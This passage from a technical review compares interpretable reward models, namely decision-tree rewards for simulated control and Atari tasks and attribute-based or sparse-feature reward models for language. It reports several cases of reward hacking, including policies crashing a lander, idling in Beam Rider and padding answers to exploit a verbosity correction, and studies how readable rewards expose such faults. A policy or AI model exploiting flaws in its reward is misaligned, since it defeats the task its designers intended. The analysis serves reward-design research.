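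To fix the problem, the researchers started a second run with the same number of comparisons, spread over the first 190 of the 200 attempts. This gave the labeller more time to react to what the policy was learning. The new tree gave positive reward for descending slowly and negative reward for descending faster than 0.55 in the simulator's units. The craft slowed as it approached the ground and landed softly.

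The researchers made this repair with later feedback rather than by adding a speed condition to the old tree. They could have done this without reading the tree, and the same change to the feedback schedule might have helped a neural reward just as much.

The second run was also an easier test because the policy trained on the finished tree for only 10 attempts, compared with 100 in the first run, so it had little time to find new faults. There was only one run of each kind, and the labeller presumably knew about the earlier crashes. FoodLava provides somewhat better evidence. There too, the first tree's highest-reward leaf extended beyond the food area, and the policy sometimes stopped short of the food. In the second run, the researchers collected comparisons for 300 attempts instead of 100, then trained the policy on the finished tree for another 100. The new tree's highest-reward leaf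 stayed inside the food area, and the true reward did not decline.

### A car rewarded for facing away from its goal

In RoboCar, a four-wheeled car must drive around four obstacles to a goal whose position changes with every attempt. The same 62 people each compared ten pairs of recordings, which gave 620 labels. The recordings came from a policy trained on a hand-written reward, and the algorithm fitted the tree only after everyone had answered. Participants therefore could not see the behaviour the tree led to and object to it.

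Policies trained on the tree sometimes reached the goal. At other times they made no move towards it and seemed only to keep the car near the line along which it had started. The tree amounts to these rules, where each row applies only if the rows above it don't:

| Condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.16 from the goal | Highest |
| Less than 5.84 from the goal | Positive, but smaller |
| More than about 1.7 to either side of the starting line | Negative |
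| Facing more than about 124° away from the goal | Positive |
| Facing closer to the goal's direction | Negative |

The first two rules are sensible. Bewley and Lecue traced the third to how each attempt began. The car always started facing right, so it reached the goal more easily when the goal was also on the right. In most successful recordings, it drove more or less straight ahead. Staying near the starting line was therefore correlated with success but did not cause it.

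Bewley and Lecue attribute the last two rules to the obstacles. Cars that reached the goal had often turned away from it first to get around an obstacle, while many unsuccessful cars drove straight at the goal and sat against an obstacle for many time steps. So when the car was far from the goal, facing it was more common in bad recordings than in good ones. A better tree would have penalised touching an obstacle, which was among the available measurements. Bewley and Lecue aren't sure why the algorithm did not use that measurement. They could not explain one other split on the car's direction and put it down to chance.

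A readable reward also lets researchers trace a failure through training. The researchers counted how many steps the policy spent in each leaf during each of its 1,000 attempts. By attempt 50 it had learned to avoid the penalties for leaving the starting line, and it then explored little else. Its visits to the goal leaf increased slowly, peaked around attempt 700 and declined. Attempts 950 and 975 were both in the top 10% by learned reward, and the total reward alone would not have distinguished them, but in one the car approached the goal and in the other it drove straight ahead with the goal behind it.

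This is the study's most detailed diagnosis, though part of it remains a hypothesis. Bewley and Lecue did not rebalance the recordings and retrain, which would have tested whether the imbalance caused the faulty rules. Another of their results suggests that the imbalance alone was not enough. When a program labelled the same recordings according to the hand-written reward, policies trained on the resulting tree performed as well as the policy that had made the recordings. Either the human labels or the way the survey chose its pairs must have contributed to the failure. The survey picked pairs at random, whereas the program labelled pairs that the algorithm had selected to correct overrated trajectories.

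So the tree left little doubt about which rules were bad, but it didn't show why the algorithm had learned them. An engineer could delete the last two rules immediately, but to stop the algorithm from learning them again, they would need to know whether to change the recordings, the labellers or the choice of pairs.

### Trees for flying jets

*Reward Learning with Trees* applies a revised version of the algorithm to three harder tasks in a simulated jet. In Follow, the jet must turn and fly alongside another aircraft. In Chase, it pursues an aircraft that turns at random, without dropping below an altitude of 50. In Land, it approaches a runway. The tree can use 30 measurements, such as distance and roll angle, which the researchers chose with the help of aerospace engineers.

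The revised algorithm makes the split that most reduces the number of comparisons the tree gets wrong. It also grows the tree from scratch at every update, because the old practice of extending the existing tree had locked in poor early choices. Each run used 1,000 comparisons of 200 trajectories. A program made all the comparisons according to a known true reward, so the researchers could measure how much true reward was lost by learning from preferences. They define regret as

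$$\text{regret} = \frac{J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{learned}}}{J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{random}}}$$

where each J is the true reward earned by a policy that uses the true reward, uses the learned reward, or acts at random. A regret of 0 means that the learned reward served as well as the true one, and 1 means that the policy did no better than chance. These are the medians of ten runs:

| Task | Neural reward | Tree, revised splitting | Tree, original splitting |
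|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The neural reward was better on all three tasks, by a small to moderate margin. But the revised trees predicted the comparisons more accurately than the networks did on Follow and Land, so accuracy was again a poor guide to the quality of the resulting policy. Trees did worst on Follow, which has the simplest true reward, a weighted sum of three measurements. This may be because a tree can only approximate a linear function in steps. The gap between trees and networks narrowed as the true reward became more complicated, but the researchers say that more experiments are needed to confirm the pattern.

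The low regret is encouraging, but these experiments did not optimise the rewards very hard. The policy was a planner that looked ten steps ahead and considered 200 action sequences, in ten rounds of 20, before each move. A policy that searched longer might find faults in the rewards that this one missed. Regret also doesn't distinguish between exploiting the reward and failing to learn the task, so the 0.120 on Follow does not measure hacking.

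The researchers examined the best of the ten trees for Chase, which has 17 leaves. The true reward deducts 100 below an altitude of 50, and the tree had learned this threshold. Its policy broke the limit in only 8 of 500 trajectories. The true reward also deducts one point for each unit the distance to the other aircraft differs from 20, but the tree had not learned this target. The smallest distance in any of its rules was 43.3, so those rules treated distances of 20 and 40 alike, although the true reward differs by 20 points between them. The tree also included measurements that play no part in the true reward.

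Despite these faults, the policy did slightly better than one that used the true reward directly. The researchers suggest that some of the extra conditions may have helped, such as a penalty for letting the distance grow. Reading the tree therefore revealed the missed target, which was not apparent from the policy's score. But the readers had written the true reward and knew to look for a distance of 20. Someone without the formula would have had to notice that no rule set a minimum distance, which a software engineer might miss even if a pilot might not.

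Trees also let researchers trace a reward back to the comparisons behind it. The leaf for altitudes below 50 contained 30 time steps from four trajectories. The researchers found 49 comparisons between trajectories that had visited this leaf and trajectories that had visited its neighbour above the limit. Every comparison favoured the trajectory that had not visited the low-altitude leaf.

The same method exposed a mistake elsewhere in the tree. One leaf contained a single time step, which came from the eighth-best trajectory. Under the formula above, a leaf visited by only one trajectory receives that trajectory's score per step. The leaf was therefore scored as part of a good flight, although the jet was more than 73 units from its target at that moment. Such a mistake would be much harder to trace in a neural reward, because every label adjusts weights that affect many predictions. Tracing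 could plausibly save an engineer a good deal of time in deciding which labels to check or which new comparisons to request, but the study does not measure this.

*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) presents the method as a way to capture the judgement of fast-jet pilots, who recognise good handling but can't always put it into words. It proposes using the trees to score flights and explain the scores to trainees. No pilots took part in the study. The same kind of program as before supplied the comparisons, and the regret figures and the Chase tree are the ones already described, so the paper suggests a new use for reward trees without adding independent evidence that they work. Bewley's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents*, lists thorough evaluations with users in real-world domains among future work.

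### Why coarse leaves are exploitable

The leaf formula does provide one protection that the word-count reward lacks, a limit on how much a policy can score. Each leaf's reward is an average of the labelled trajectories' scores per step, so it can't exceed the score per step of the best of those trajectories. No policy can therefore outscore that trajectory in an attempt of the same length.

But a policy can hack a reward without a record score, by earning a good score through bad behaviour. A coarse leaf allows this because it gives the same reward to every state inside it. The crashing lander and a craft hovering gently at the same height would have received the same reward from that leaf.

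Large leaves can be exploited even when the labels contain no mistakes. In one FoodLava experiment, a program made all the comparisons from the true reward, and the algorithm produced a tree with nine leaves. The leaf with the highest reward extended below the food, and some policies stopped there. In another run, the program compared the policy's own attempts during training. The highest-reward leaf then began at 7.95 across and 8.06 up, while the food began at 8 and 8, so there was almost nothing to exploit. Bewley and Lecue did not train a neural reward on any of these tasks, so it is unclear whether a network would have had smaller gaps or just less visible ones.

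Allowing more leaves might not close the gap. The algorithm keeps a split only if it improves the fit to the comparisons enough to justify the extra leaf. If nearly all the labelled trajectories that come close to the food also reach it, a split at the food's edge improves the fit very little, and pruning will tend to remove it. To prevent this, the labeller has to see some trajectories that stop just short of the food, but the policy may not produce any until it has learned to exploit the leaf. The missed distance in Chase may have a similar cause, since the researchers suspect the data had too few comparisons to show that 20 was better than 40.

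## Differentiable trees that show a flaw before the policy is trained

Bewley and Lecue did not notice that their lander's tree had no speed condition until the policy had learned to crash. Kalra and Brown read their trees before training any policy, and propose them as "a kind of alignment debugger tool". They also wanted to learn rewards from images. Bewley and Lecue's algorithm is poorly suited to this because it splits on one measurement at a time, and a single pixel is rarely informative. A differentiable tree can weigh every pixel at each split, and the gradient methods that train neural networks can fit the whole tree at once.

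### Soft questions and averaged leaves

An ordinary tree sends each input either left or right. A differentiable tree sends it both ways, with a probability for each. The probability of going left at node i is

$$p_i(x) = \sigma(\beta(w_i \cdot x + b_i)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where x is the input, training sets the weights wᵢ and the constant bᵢ, and β controls how sharp the decision is. A weighted sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a large positive one gives a probability close to 1. For Atari games, Kalra and Brown add a layer of image filters before the weighted sum.

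The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along the path to it. If P_ℓ(x) is this probability for leaf ℓ and v_ℓ is the leaf's value, the reward is

$$r(x) = \sum_\ell P_\ell(x)\, v_\ell$$

Kalra and Brown tried two kinds of leaf. In the first, the designer lists the possible rewards, such as 0 and 1, and the leaf learns a probability for each. In the second, the designer gives only a minimum and a maximum, and the leaf learns a value between them. Training adjusts the nodes and leaves together so that the Bradley-Terry model fits the labelled comparisons.

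This averaged reward depends on every leaf, so nobody can trace it to a few conditions. Using only the most likely leaf instead can give a very different reward. If a state goes left at the first question with probability 0.6 and left again with probability 0.7, it reaches the first leaf with probability 0.42. The other three leaves have probabilities of 0.18, 0.2 and 0.2. If the first leaf is worth 0 and the others 1, the most likely leaf gives a reward of 0, but a policy trained on the average receives 0.58. Someone who followed only the most likely path would therefore badly misjudge the policy's reward in that state.

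### A cart at the edge of its track

In CartPole, the true reward is 1 for every step on which the pole is within 12° of upright and the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre. An attempt lasts 200 steps. Kalra and Brown recorded attempts by a random policy, compared them automatically using the true reward, and fitted a tree with three decision nodes and four leaves to 2,000 comparisons.

The tree has only two inputs, the cart's position and the pole's angle, so the researchers could draw each node's decisions as a heat map over the two. The tree rewarded small angles, but no node clearly separated positions within the limits from positions beyond them. The comparisons contained little information about these limits, since position affects the true reward only while the pole is up, and the pole soon fell under the random policy.

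Kalra and Brown then trained policies with the cart starting either near the centre, as in the data, or 2.35 to 2.45 units from it. The table gives the true reward over ten training runs. The interquartile mean averages only the middle half of the results, so a few unusual runs have little effect on it.

| Reward used in training | Centre start, mean | Centre start, interquartile mean | Edge start, mean | Edge start, interquartile mean |
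|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, likeliest leaf | 200.0 | 200.0 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Tree, averaged | 190.9 | 200.0 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 179.5 | 20.7 | 8.8 |
| True reward | 200.0 | 200.0 | 172.0 | 185.3 |

The tree had the same fault as the network and failed about as badly. The network's mean of 20.7 from the edge reflects a few good results, since its interquartile mean is close to the tree's. Its lower score from the centre is also weak evidence about its reward, because three of the ten policies lost skills they had already learned.

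Kalra and Brown conclude that the tree made the fault visible before training, whereas with the network they had to train a policy to find it. They are right about the tree, but the claim about the network is doubtful, because a reward with two inputs is easy to plot whatever its form. They could have used the network to score a grid of positions and angles and coloured the grid by score, and the missing limits would probably have been just as plain.

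CartPole was also an easy test for the readers, who knew the true reward and expected the data to be biased. Even with unbiased data, the tree was probably too small to be right. The rewarded region is a rectangle on a chart of position against angle, so it has four boundaries, and three nodes give roughly three. The test also included no sound trees, so it could not measure false alarms.

### Digits, bricks and enemy ships

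Kalra and Brown next used grids in which every square shows a handwritten digit, and the digit's value is the true reward. The tree's only input was the pixels. When the grids used the digits 0 to 3 and the tree had three decision nodes, pixel heat maps showed what each node detected. One node separated the vertical stroke of a 1 from the curves of a 2.

Reading the tree also exposed a fault. When the leaves chose from a list of rewards, their most likely outputs were only 0 or 3, so the digits 1 and 2 had no reward of their own. Policies trained on this tree earned 71.7% of the best possible return. When the leaves could take any value between 0 and 3, they came close to the true rewards, and policies trained on this version earned 95.3% using the most likely leaf and 98.1% using the average across leaves. Policies trained on a neural network reward earned 99.5%.

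The trees for the Atari games were much harder to read. Each input is a stack of four video frames, and each node uses a small neural network to choose a branch. Kalra and Brown therefore sorted recorded frames by their probability of going left at a node and looked at those with the highest and lowest probabilities. This is close to a post hoc explanation, because readers can see which branches lead to which leaf but have to guess from examples what each node is testing for.

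In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and scores by hitting them. The tree rewarded frames in which many bricks were already missing, and the researchers found no sign that it detected hits. They count this as silent misalignment, since bricks go missing only when the ball hits them and the policies seemed to play as intended. The fault might matter with a better policy, because the game replaces the wall once it is cleared, and a policy rewarded for missing bricks could gain by leaving the last brick standing. A full wall is worth 432 points and the best tree's policies averaged 83.5, so few of them can have reached the last brick.

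In Beam Rider, the player scores by shooting enemy ships. One node of the tree sent frames in which a shot seemed about to hit to a leaf worth 1, and frames in which it had just hit to a leaf worth 0. A destroyed ship produces a yellow flash, but Kalra and Brown found that the screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life, so the tree had apparently treated both flashes as bad. Policies trained on the trees moved to one end of the screen and stayed alive without ever firing. Policies trained on the neural reward did the same, but the researchers could not diagnose that reward in advance.

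This is better evidence for early warning than CartPole, because nobody had planted the fault and a simple plot could not have revealed it. Still, the tree did not clearly predict the behaviour, since a reader who saw that it rewarded shots about to hit might have expected a policy that fired constantly. Nor do the idle policies confirm the diagnosis, because a reward for mere survival could also produce them. Changing the value of the leaf for destroyed ships and retraining would have tested the diagnosis, but Kalra and Brown left repairing a faulty tree to future work.

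They also knew how the game awards points, so a low reward for a hit stood out. Readers without that knowledge may need other help. In the study by Muslimani and colleagues, practitioners who had the agreement score did hardly better when they also saw a picture of how the reward ranked the recorded runs, but most preferred to have both.

### What readability cost

When Kalra and Brown first examined the Atari trees, they found leaves that no frame ever reached. They fitted the trees again with a penalty that encouraged each node to send inputs left and right equally often. These are the game scores of policies trained on each version, with the interquartile mean in brackets:

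| Reward used in training | Breakout | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, averaged | 20.2 (12.8) | 237.2 (94.9) |
| Tree, likeliest leaf | 50.0 (16.6) | 189.4 (64.1) |
| Tree with penalty, averaged | 83.5 (29.3) | 39.9 (30.2) |
| Tree with penalty, likeliest leaf | 51.5 (15.0) | 107.6 (7.6) |
| Neural network (T-REX) | 58.3 (48.9) | 323.1 (254.9) |

The neural reward had a higher interquartile mean than every tree in both games. The best tree in each game used the averaged output, which is harder to read than the most likely leaf. Without the penalty, however, the most likely leaf did better in Breakout. Kalra and Brown suspect that using the most likely leaf makes the reward too sparse. A tree with four leaves can then give only four different rewards, so a policy may improve for a long time before its reward changes.

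The neural baseline was weak. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), which introduced T-REX, reports average scores of 221.3 on Breakout and 3,335.7 on Beam Rider. Kalra and Brown took their comparisons from the same collection, but their T-REX policies reached only about a quarter of that score on Breakout and a tenth on Beam Rider. A policy can't score 3,335.7 on Beam Rider without shooting ships, so a neural reward learned from these data does not always lead to idle policies. The rewards may have differed, or Kalra and Brown's 10 million training steps may have been too few. It is therefore less certain in Beam Rider than in CartPole that the trees and the networks were equally misaligned.

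Larger trees narrow the gap in performance but are harder to read. For grids with all ten digits, Kalra and Brown used a tree with four levels of questions, 15 nodes and 16 leaves. Policies trained on its averaged output earned 97.3% of the best possible return, against 97.7% for a neural reward. But the researchers noticed only general tendencies in the tree, such as a first split between upright and rounded digits, and could not tell exactly how it sorted them. Using only the likeliest leaf, which gives rules a person can trace, also reduced the tree's accuracy on held-out comparisons from 90.8% to 81.8%.

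### Small models and causal confusion

A small tree might still be safer than a large network if its size kept it from fitting accidental patterns. Tien and colleagues tested how size affects neural reward models. They measured how far each learned reward was from the true one using EPIC, a distance that ignores some differences that can't affect which policy is best. The result depends on the situations chosen for the comparison.

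| Hidden layers of the reward network | Distance on the reward's training data | Distance on situations the policy reached |
|---|---|---|
| 128 and 64 units | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| 256, 256 and 256 units | 0.210 | 0.707 |

The larger network matched the true reward better on its training data but worse on the states the policy reached. Yet larger networks did not reliably lead to worse policies. In the feeding task with the most data, performance rose steadily with network size. In the reaching task, it rose and then fell below that of the smallest network. With little data, larger networks tended to do worse. Restricting size somewhat may therefore help, but the CartPole tree was tiny and still had no clear limit on the cart's position.

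The comparisons themselves can cause confusion that changing the model would not fix. Tien and colleagues simulated labellers who make random errors, and policy performance fell sharply while test accuracy stayed high. When they hid the food from the feeding robot's reward model, the success rate fell from 0.973 to 0.040, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A tree with the same inputs could not have rewarded keeping the food on the spoon either. Someone reading the tree could have seen that food was not among its inputs, but a list of the network's inputs would have shown the same thing.

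Scratching an itch could be a better test of trees. The robot must touch the right spot, move far enough from its last point of contact and not press too hard. Tien and colleagues' networks had all the information they needed but never learned this combination, even with more data, larger models and no irrelevant inputs. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input that recorded whether the robot had scratched. Trees are good at representing conditions that must all hold, so they might do better, but neither Kalra and Brown nor Bewley and Lecue tried them on this task.

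### Probing an opaque reward

Researchers were already inspecting neural rewards for Atari games in 2019. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* shows the frames that each reward model scored highest and lowest, with maps of the parts of the image that mattered. It concludes that the networks seemed to be learning relevant features. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) does the same on 15 held-out recordings per game. Kalra and Brown's method sorts frames similarly, but separately at each node. This may be the tree's advantage in Beam Rider, where comparing two frames at a single node revealed the flash. The highest- and lowest-scoring frames for a whole network might have differed in some other way that hid it.

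A more active approach is to invent inputs and see how the reward responds. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict the reward in a small maze, where the true reward was 1 for reaching a goal square and 0 otherwise. A saliency map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the state after each move, so it couldn't be detecting whether the player had just covered a previously visible goal. They guessed that it predicted 1 whenever no goal was visible, since the player hides the goal on reaching it. To test this, they edited the images. The network predicted about 1 with no goal, about 0 with two goals when the player had reached one of them, and a negative reward with many goals.

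They identified the wrong rule in an opaque network without using a policy trained on it. The same method would probably have worked on the CartPole network if someone had moved the cart past the limit while keeping the pole upright. For Beam Rider, someone could have given the neural reward pairs of frames that differed only in the flash. But they would first have had to suspect the flash, and in Kalra and Brown's study the tree raised that suspicion.

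Finding a wrong rule doesn't establish that a policy will exploit it. Michaud and colleagues tested their maze reward model in a new maze with two goals. Its rewards there were badly wrong, but the policy trained on them earned almost as much as one trained on the true reward. In the game Seaquest, their reward model relied mostly on the score display. The model became much noisier when they removed the display, but the model still produced a policy that scored 540, compared with 934 for the true reward. They warn that methods for interpreting reward models can miss problems and create a false sense of security.

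Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, make a reward easier to read by removing potential-based shaping, which doesn't affect which policy is best. Their algorithm searches for a potential that makes most rewards close to zero, or makes consecutive rewards similar, and then plots the result. When they added shaping to a simple maze reward, the algorithm recovered something close to the original. Rewards learned from comparisons stayed noisy, and they think the remaining noise probably reflects real errors. For a task too large to plot in full, they plotted the reward along an expert's runs. A similar plot for CartPole would have shown the cart staying near the centre and missed the fault at the edge.

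Saliency maps are also open to interpretation. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers used them on game-playing policies and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to falsify. They recommend treating the maps as a source of hypotheses to test. The same advice applies to Kalra and Brown's extreme frames, since two frames differ in many ways and the viewer decides which difference matters. Tien and colleagues drew their maps from runs by policies already trained on the faulty rewards, so the maps explained failures but came too late to warn of them.

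*CriticHack* (2026) describes a check that needs no explanation of the reward. It tests visual rewards for robots that sometimes handle the wrong object. The robot's initial policy makes one set of attempts, a person or simulator labels the outcomes, and the researchers compare the average reward for wrong-object attempts with the averages for successes and for all attempts. If the wrong-object attempts score above the overall average, even light training will make them more common. In nine studies, the rewards that the check flagged led to more wrong-object attempts than the true reward did, and the others did not. The researchers made seven of the nine predictions before training. This is stronger evidence of prediction than Kalra and Brown offer, but the check covers only failures that somebody has named and that the initial policy already produces. It might have caught the flash in Beam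 Rider, if the initial policy sometimes hit ships, but not the fault in CartPole, where an initial policy would hardly ever leave the track with the pole up.

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) samples many rewards that fit the same comparisons, then calculates how well a policy does across them. If a policy's worst plausible results are poor, it may be exploiting a doubtful part of the reward. However, the method assumes that the model has learned the relevant features, and the paper leaves detecting a missing feature to future work.

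### Trees since 2024

Nobody appears to have repeated Kalra and Brown's experiments in 2025 or 2026, either on new tasks or with readers who don't know the true reward. The closest later work on rewards is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2025). Designers rank several feedback signals by importance, and a decision tree compares runs in that order. A separate reward model then learns from these comparisons. People can read the tree, but the policy trains on the reward model, which may have learned something else.

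Most recent tree research concerns policies rather than rewards. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) finds that training a full differentiable tree is unstable, because a change near the top can alter everything below it. Growing the tree gradually avoided this instability and used a limited number of nodes more effectively, which might also help with reward trees. The paper assumes, but does not test, that fewer nodes make a tree easier to read. *ReShap* (2026) prints trees cut to three levels for readability but measures performance with the full versions, so the printed trees omit some of the rules behind the results. *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes each policy by a few meaningful attributes and uses people's preferences to choose among policies.

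Recent work has pursued readable rewards for control in other ways. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a research programme for learning rewards separately from policies so that people can inspect, edit and reuse them. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asks people to tag each preference with a reason, such as safety or smoothness, and trains one model to predict both the preference and the reason. A predicted reason is easier to read than a heat map, but it is a second output of the model rather than a step in calculating the reward. The model could therefore correctly predict that people value safety in a run and still base its score on something else.

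## Language reward models with a readable final step

Some reward models for language calculate the score from readable quantities, rather than just predicting those quantities alongside it. Language has no ready-made measurements like height or distance to a goal, so a large neural network first turns the prompt and the answer into numbers for named qualities, such as helpfulness or verbosity. A simple final step that anyone can check then combines these numbers into the score, but the network that produces them remains opaque.

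### Named attributes weighted by prompt

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), Wang, Xiong and colleagues built ArmoRM from an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters. As a language model reads text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. ArmoRM predicts 19 ratings, each as a weighted sum of the last layer's activations at the end of the answer. Wang and colleagues fitted the weights to roughly 585,000 rated examples from eight datasets and left the rest of the network unchanged.

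People supplied some of the ratings and GPT-4 supplied others. Where two datasets rated similar attributes, ArmoRM keeps both, so it has two scores for helpfulness. Five of the 19 attributes concern code.

A second, much smaller network reads only the prompt and gives each attribute a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Safety should get a large weight when someone asks for something dangerous and a small one when someone asks for help with algebra. Wang and colleagues trained this network on about a million comparisons. Because the weights depend only on the prompt, a policy can't change them by rewording its answer, although in a longer conversation its earlier replies become part of the prompt and can affect them.

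Most of the predicted ratings were strongly correlated with verbosity, so any mixture of them would have favoured long answers. ArmoRM therefore subtracts a multiple of the verbosity rating from each attribute before mixing them. If rᵢ is attribute i, r_verb the verbosity rating and gᵢ(x) the weight for prompt x, the score is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\bigl(r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verb}}\bigr)$$

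Wang and colleagues chose each λᵢ so that the corrected attribute had no rank correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback, one of the eight datasets. With ordinary correlation, λᵢ would be the slope of the line that best predicts the attribute from verbosity. If that slope is 0.6 for helpfulness, an answer with helpfulness 0.8 and verbosity 0.9 drops to 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.26. An answer with helpfulness 0.7 and verbosity 0.4 drops only to 0.46, so the shorter answer now scores higher.

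The correction holds only on average. Suppose the slope is 1 on half the prompts and 0.2 on the other half. A single λ of 0.6 brings the overall correlation to about zero, but each unit of verbosity still raises the reward by 0.4 on the first half and lowers it by 0.4 on the second. A policy can learn to pad its answers only on prompts where this raises the reward. Its answers may also drift away from those in UltraFeedback, where the correlation was zero.

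Wang and colleagues break down one score in ArmoRM's model card, the documentation published with the model. The prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful" and the answer is a bare list of nine words. After the verbosity correction, the three attributes with the largest coefficients are code complexity (0.199), verbosity (−0.109) and instruction following (0.079). The predicted verbosity is 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 4, or 0.359 on the model's internal scale, so verbosity contributes −0.109 × 0.359 = −0.039 to the score.

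The largest coefficient is therefore for code complexity, even though the answer contains no code. This is not mentioned in the documentation. The attribute's training ratings came from a dataset of coding answers, so on ordinary prose it may measure something different from what its name suggests. A neural reward model with a single output might have the same quirk, but nobody would find it by printing three numbers.

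### A decision tree over attribute scores

In January 2025 Min Li published a reward model that replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree. Li published it with RLHFlow, the open-source project behind ArmoRM. Li first used such trees to study how people and language models judge 2,448 pairs of answers from HelpSteer2. People had rated each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Verbosity here means the amount of detail relative to what the prompt asked for, not word count.

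Li's trees compare two answers instead of scoring one. Each question concerns the difference between the answers on one attribute, such as whether the first is at least half a point more helpful. The algorithm picks the question that minimises

$$L = -\sum_{c} n_c\,\bigl[p_c \ln p_c + (1-p_c)\ln(1-p_c)\bigr]$$

where c runs over the two branches, n_c is the number of pairs in a branch and p_c is the share of them in which the judge preferred the first answer. Take 100 pairs, half of them won by the first answer. If a question about helpfulness creates two branches of 50 with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is 50.0. If a question about verbosity yields shares of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 67.3, so the algorithm asks about helpfulness. Li stopped after three levels of questions, which balanced accuracy and readability on validation data.

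Li grew one tree from people's preferences and others from the preferences of language models. Li showed each model every pair in both orders and kept only the judgements that did not change with the order. The human tree splits first on helpfulness, then correctness, then coherence, and GPT-4o's tree is nearly the same. The tree for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, splits first on verbosity. Averages over 100 resampled trees per judge gave similar results. The models that agreed least with people relied heavily on verbosity, which people relied on very little.

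This is a useful warning about using a small model as a judge. The finding about people is less certain, because the annotators rated both answers before choosing between them. If a long answer impressed them, they may have rated it as more helpful, and the tree would then link their choice to helpfulness rather than to the answer's length. This is a real possibility, since Wang and colleagues found that most attributes rise with verbosity.

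To turn the analysis into a reward model, Li started from two opaque Skywork reward models, with 27 and 8 billion parameters. As in ArmoRM, Li refitted only the last layer, here to predict the five HelpSteer2 ratings. A three-level decision tree then predicts people's preferences from the differences between two responses' predicted ratings.

RLHFlow's documentation, *Interpreting Language Model Preferences Through the Lens of Decision Trees*, applies the smaller model to two answers to a word problem in which Jane divides nine apples among herself and two siblings. One answer gives each person three apples, while the other leaves Jane out and divides by two.

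| Attribute | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.96 | 2.17 | 1.79 |
| Correctness | 3.97 | 2.20 | 1.77 |
| Coherence | 3.86 | 3.20 | 0.66 |
| Complexity | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| Verbosity | 1.49 | 1.46 | 0.03 |

The tree first compares the two answers on helpfulness, where the gap is large, and evidently selects the correct one. A reader can also see that verbosity had almost no effect on the verdict. The table can't show how the network identified the second answer as wrong.

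The larger model's tree separates answers at differences of 0.03 in predicted helpfulness, less than a hundredth of the scale. Such fine thresholds can make its comparisons inconsistent. For example, a tree might go by helpfulness when the gap exceeds 0.03 and by correctness otherwise. If answers A, B and C have helpfulness scores of 3.04, 3.02 and 3.00 and correctness scores of 1, 2 and 3, then B beats A and C beats B on correctness, but A beats C on helpfulness. A training algorithm that needs one score per answer can't get it directly from such a tree and would have to compare each answer with a fixed reference.

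### Scores from sparse features

ArmoRM and Li's trees need people or models to rate thousands of answers on every attribute. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents SARM, a reward model that instead uses readable quantities a language model has already learned.

A single activation inside a language model is usually hard to interpret, because the model uses each one for many unrelated purposes. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the whole list of activations in terms of a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. If h is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes

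$$z = \text{TopK}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)\bigr), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The matrix W_enc produces one number per feature, and TopK keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. From the numbers that remain, W_dec computes an approximation, ĥ, of the original activations h. Training adjusts both matrices and b to make ĥ as close to h as possible. Since only a few features can be active at a time, each tends to specialise in something that recurs in the text. In the version of SARM based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, h has 4,096 entries, and at most 192 of the 65,536 features are active at a time.

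Zhang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 50 million text sequences from the web, using the activations halfway through the language model at the last token of a sentence. They then discarded the later layers and attached one weight wᵢ to each feature, so that the reward is

$$r = \sum_i z_i\, w_i$$

They fitted the weights to Skywork's collection of 80,000 comparisons with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. They froze the autoencoder but kept training the layers below it, so what activates each feature could still change.

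The features have no names at first. Zhang and colleagues collected the passages that activated each one and asked GPT-4o to describe what they had in common. These are some of the results:

| Feature | Description | Weight | One passage that activates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58353 | Calculations and programming | +0.000801 | A remark that an approach makes code reusable |
| 5500 | General advice | +0.000763 | The same remark |
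| 60427 | Ethical considerations | +0.000706 | An invitation to ask further questions |
| 17289 | Harmful actions and advice | −0.000877 | Advice to delete the traces of a hack |

To trace a score, a reader multiplies each active feature's strength by its weight. If features 60427 and 17289 are active with strengths of 3 and 2, they contribute 3 × 0.000706 − 2 × 0.000877 = 0.000364 between them. (The strengths are invented, as Zhang and colleagues print only the weights.)

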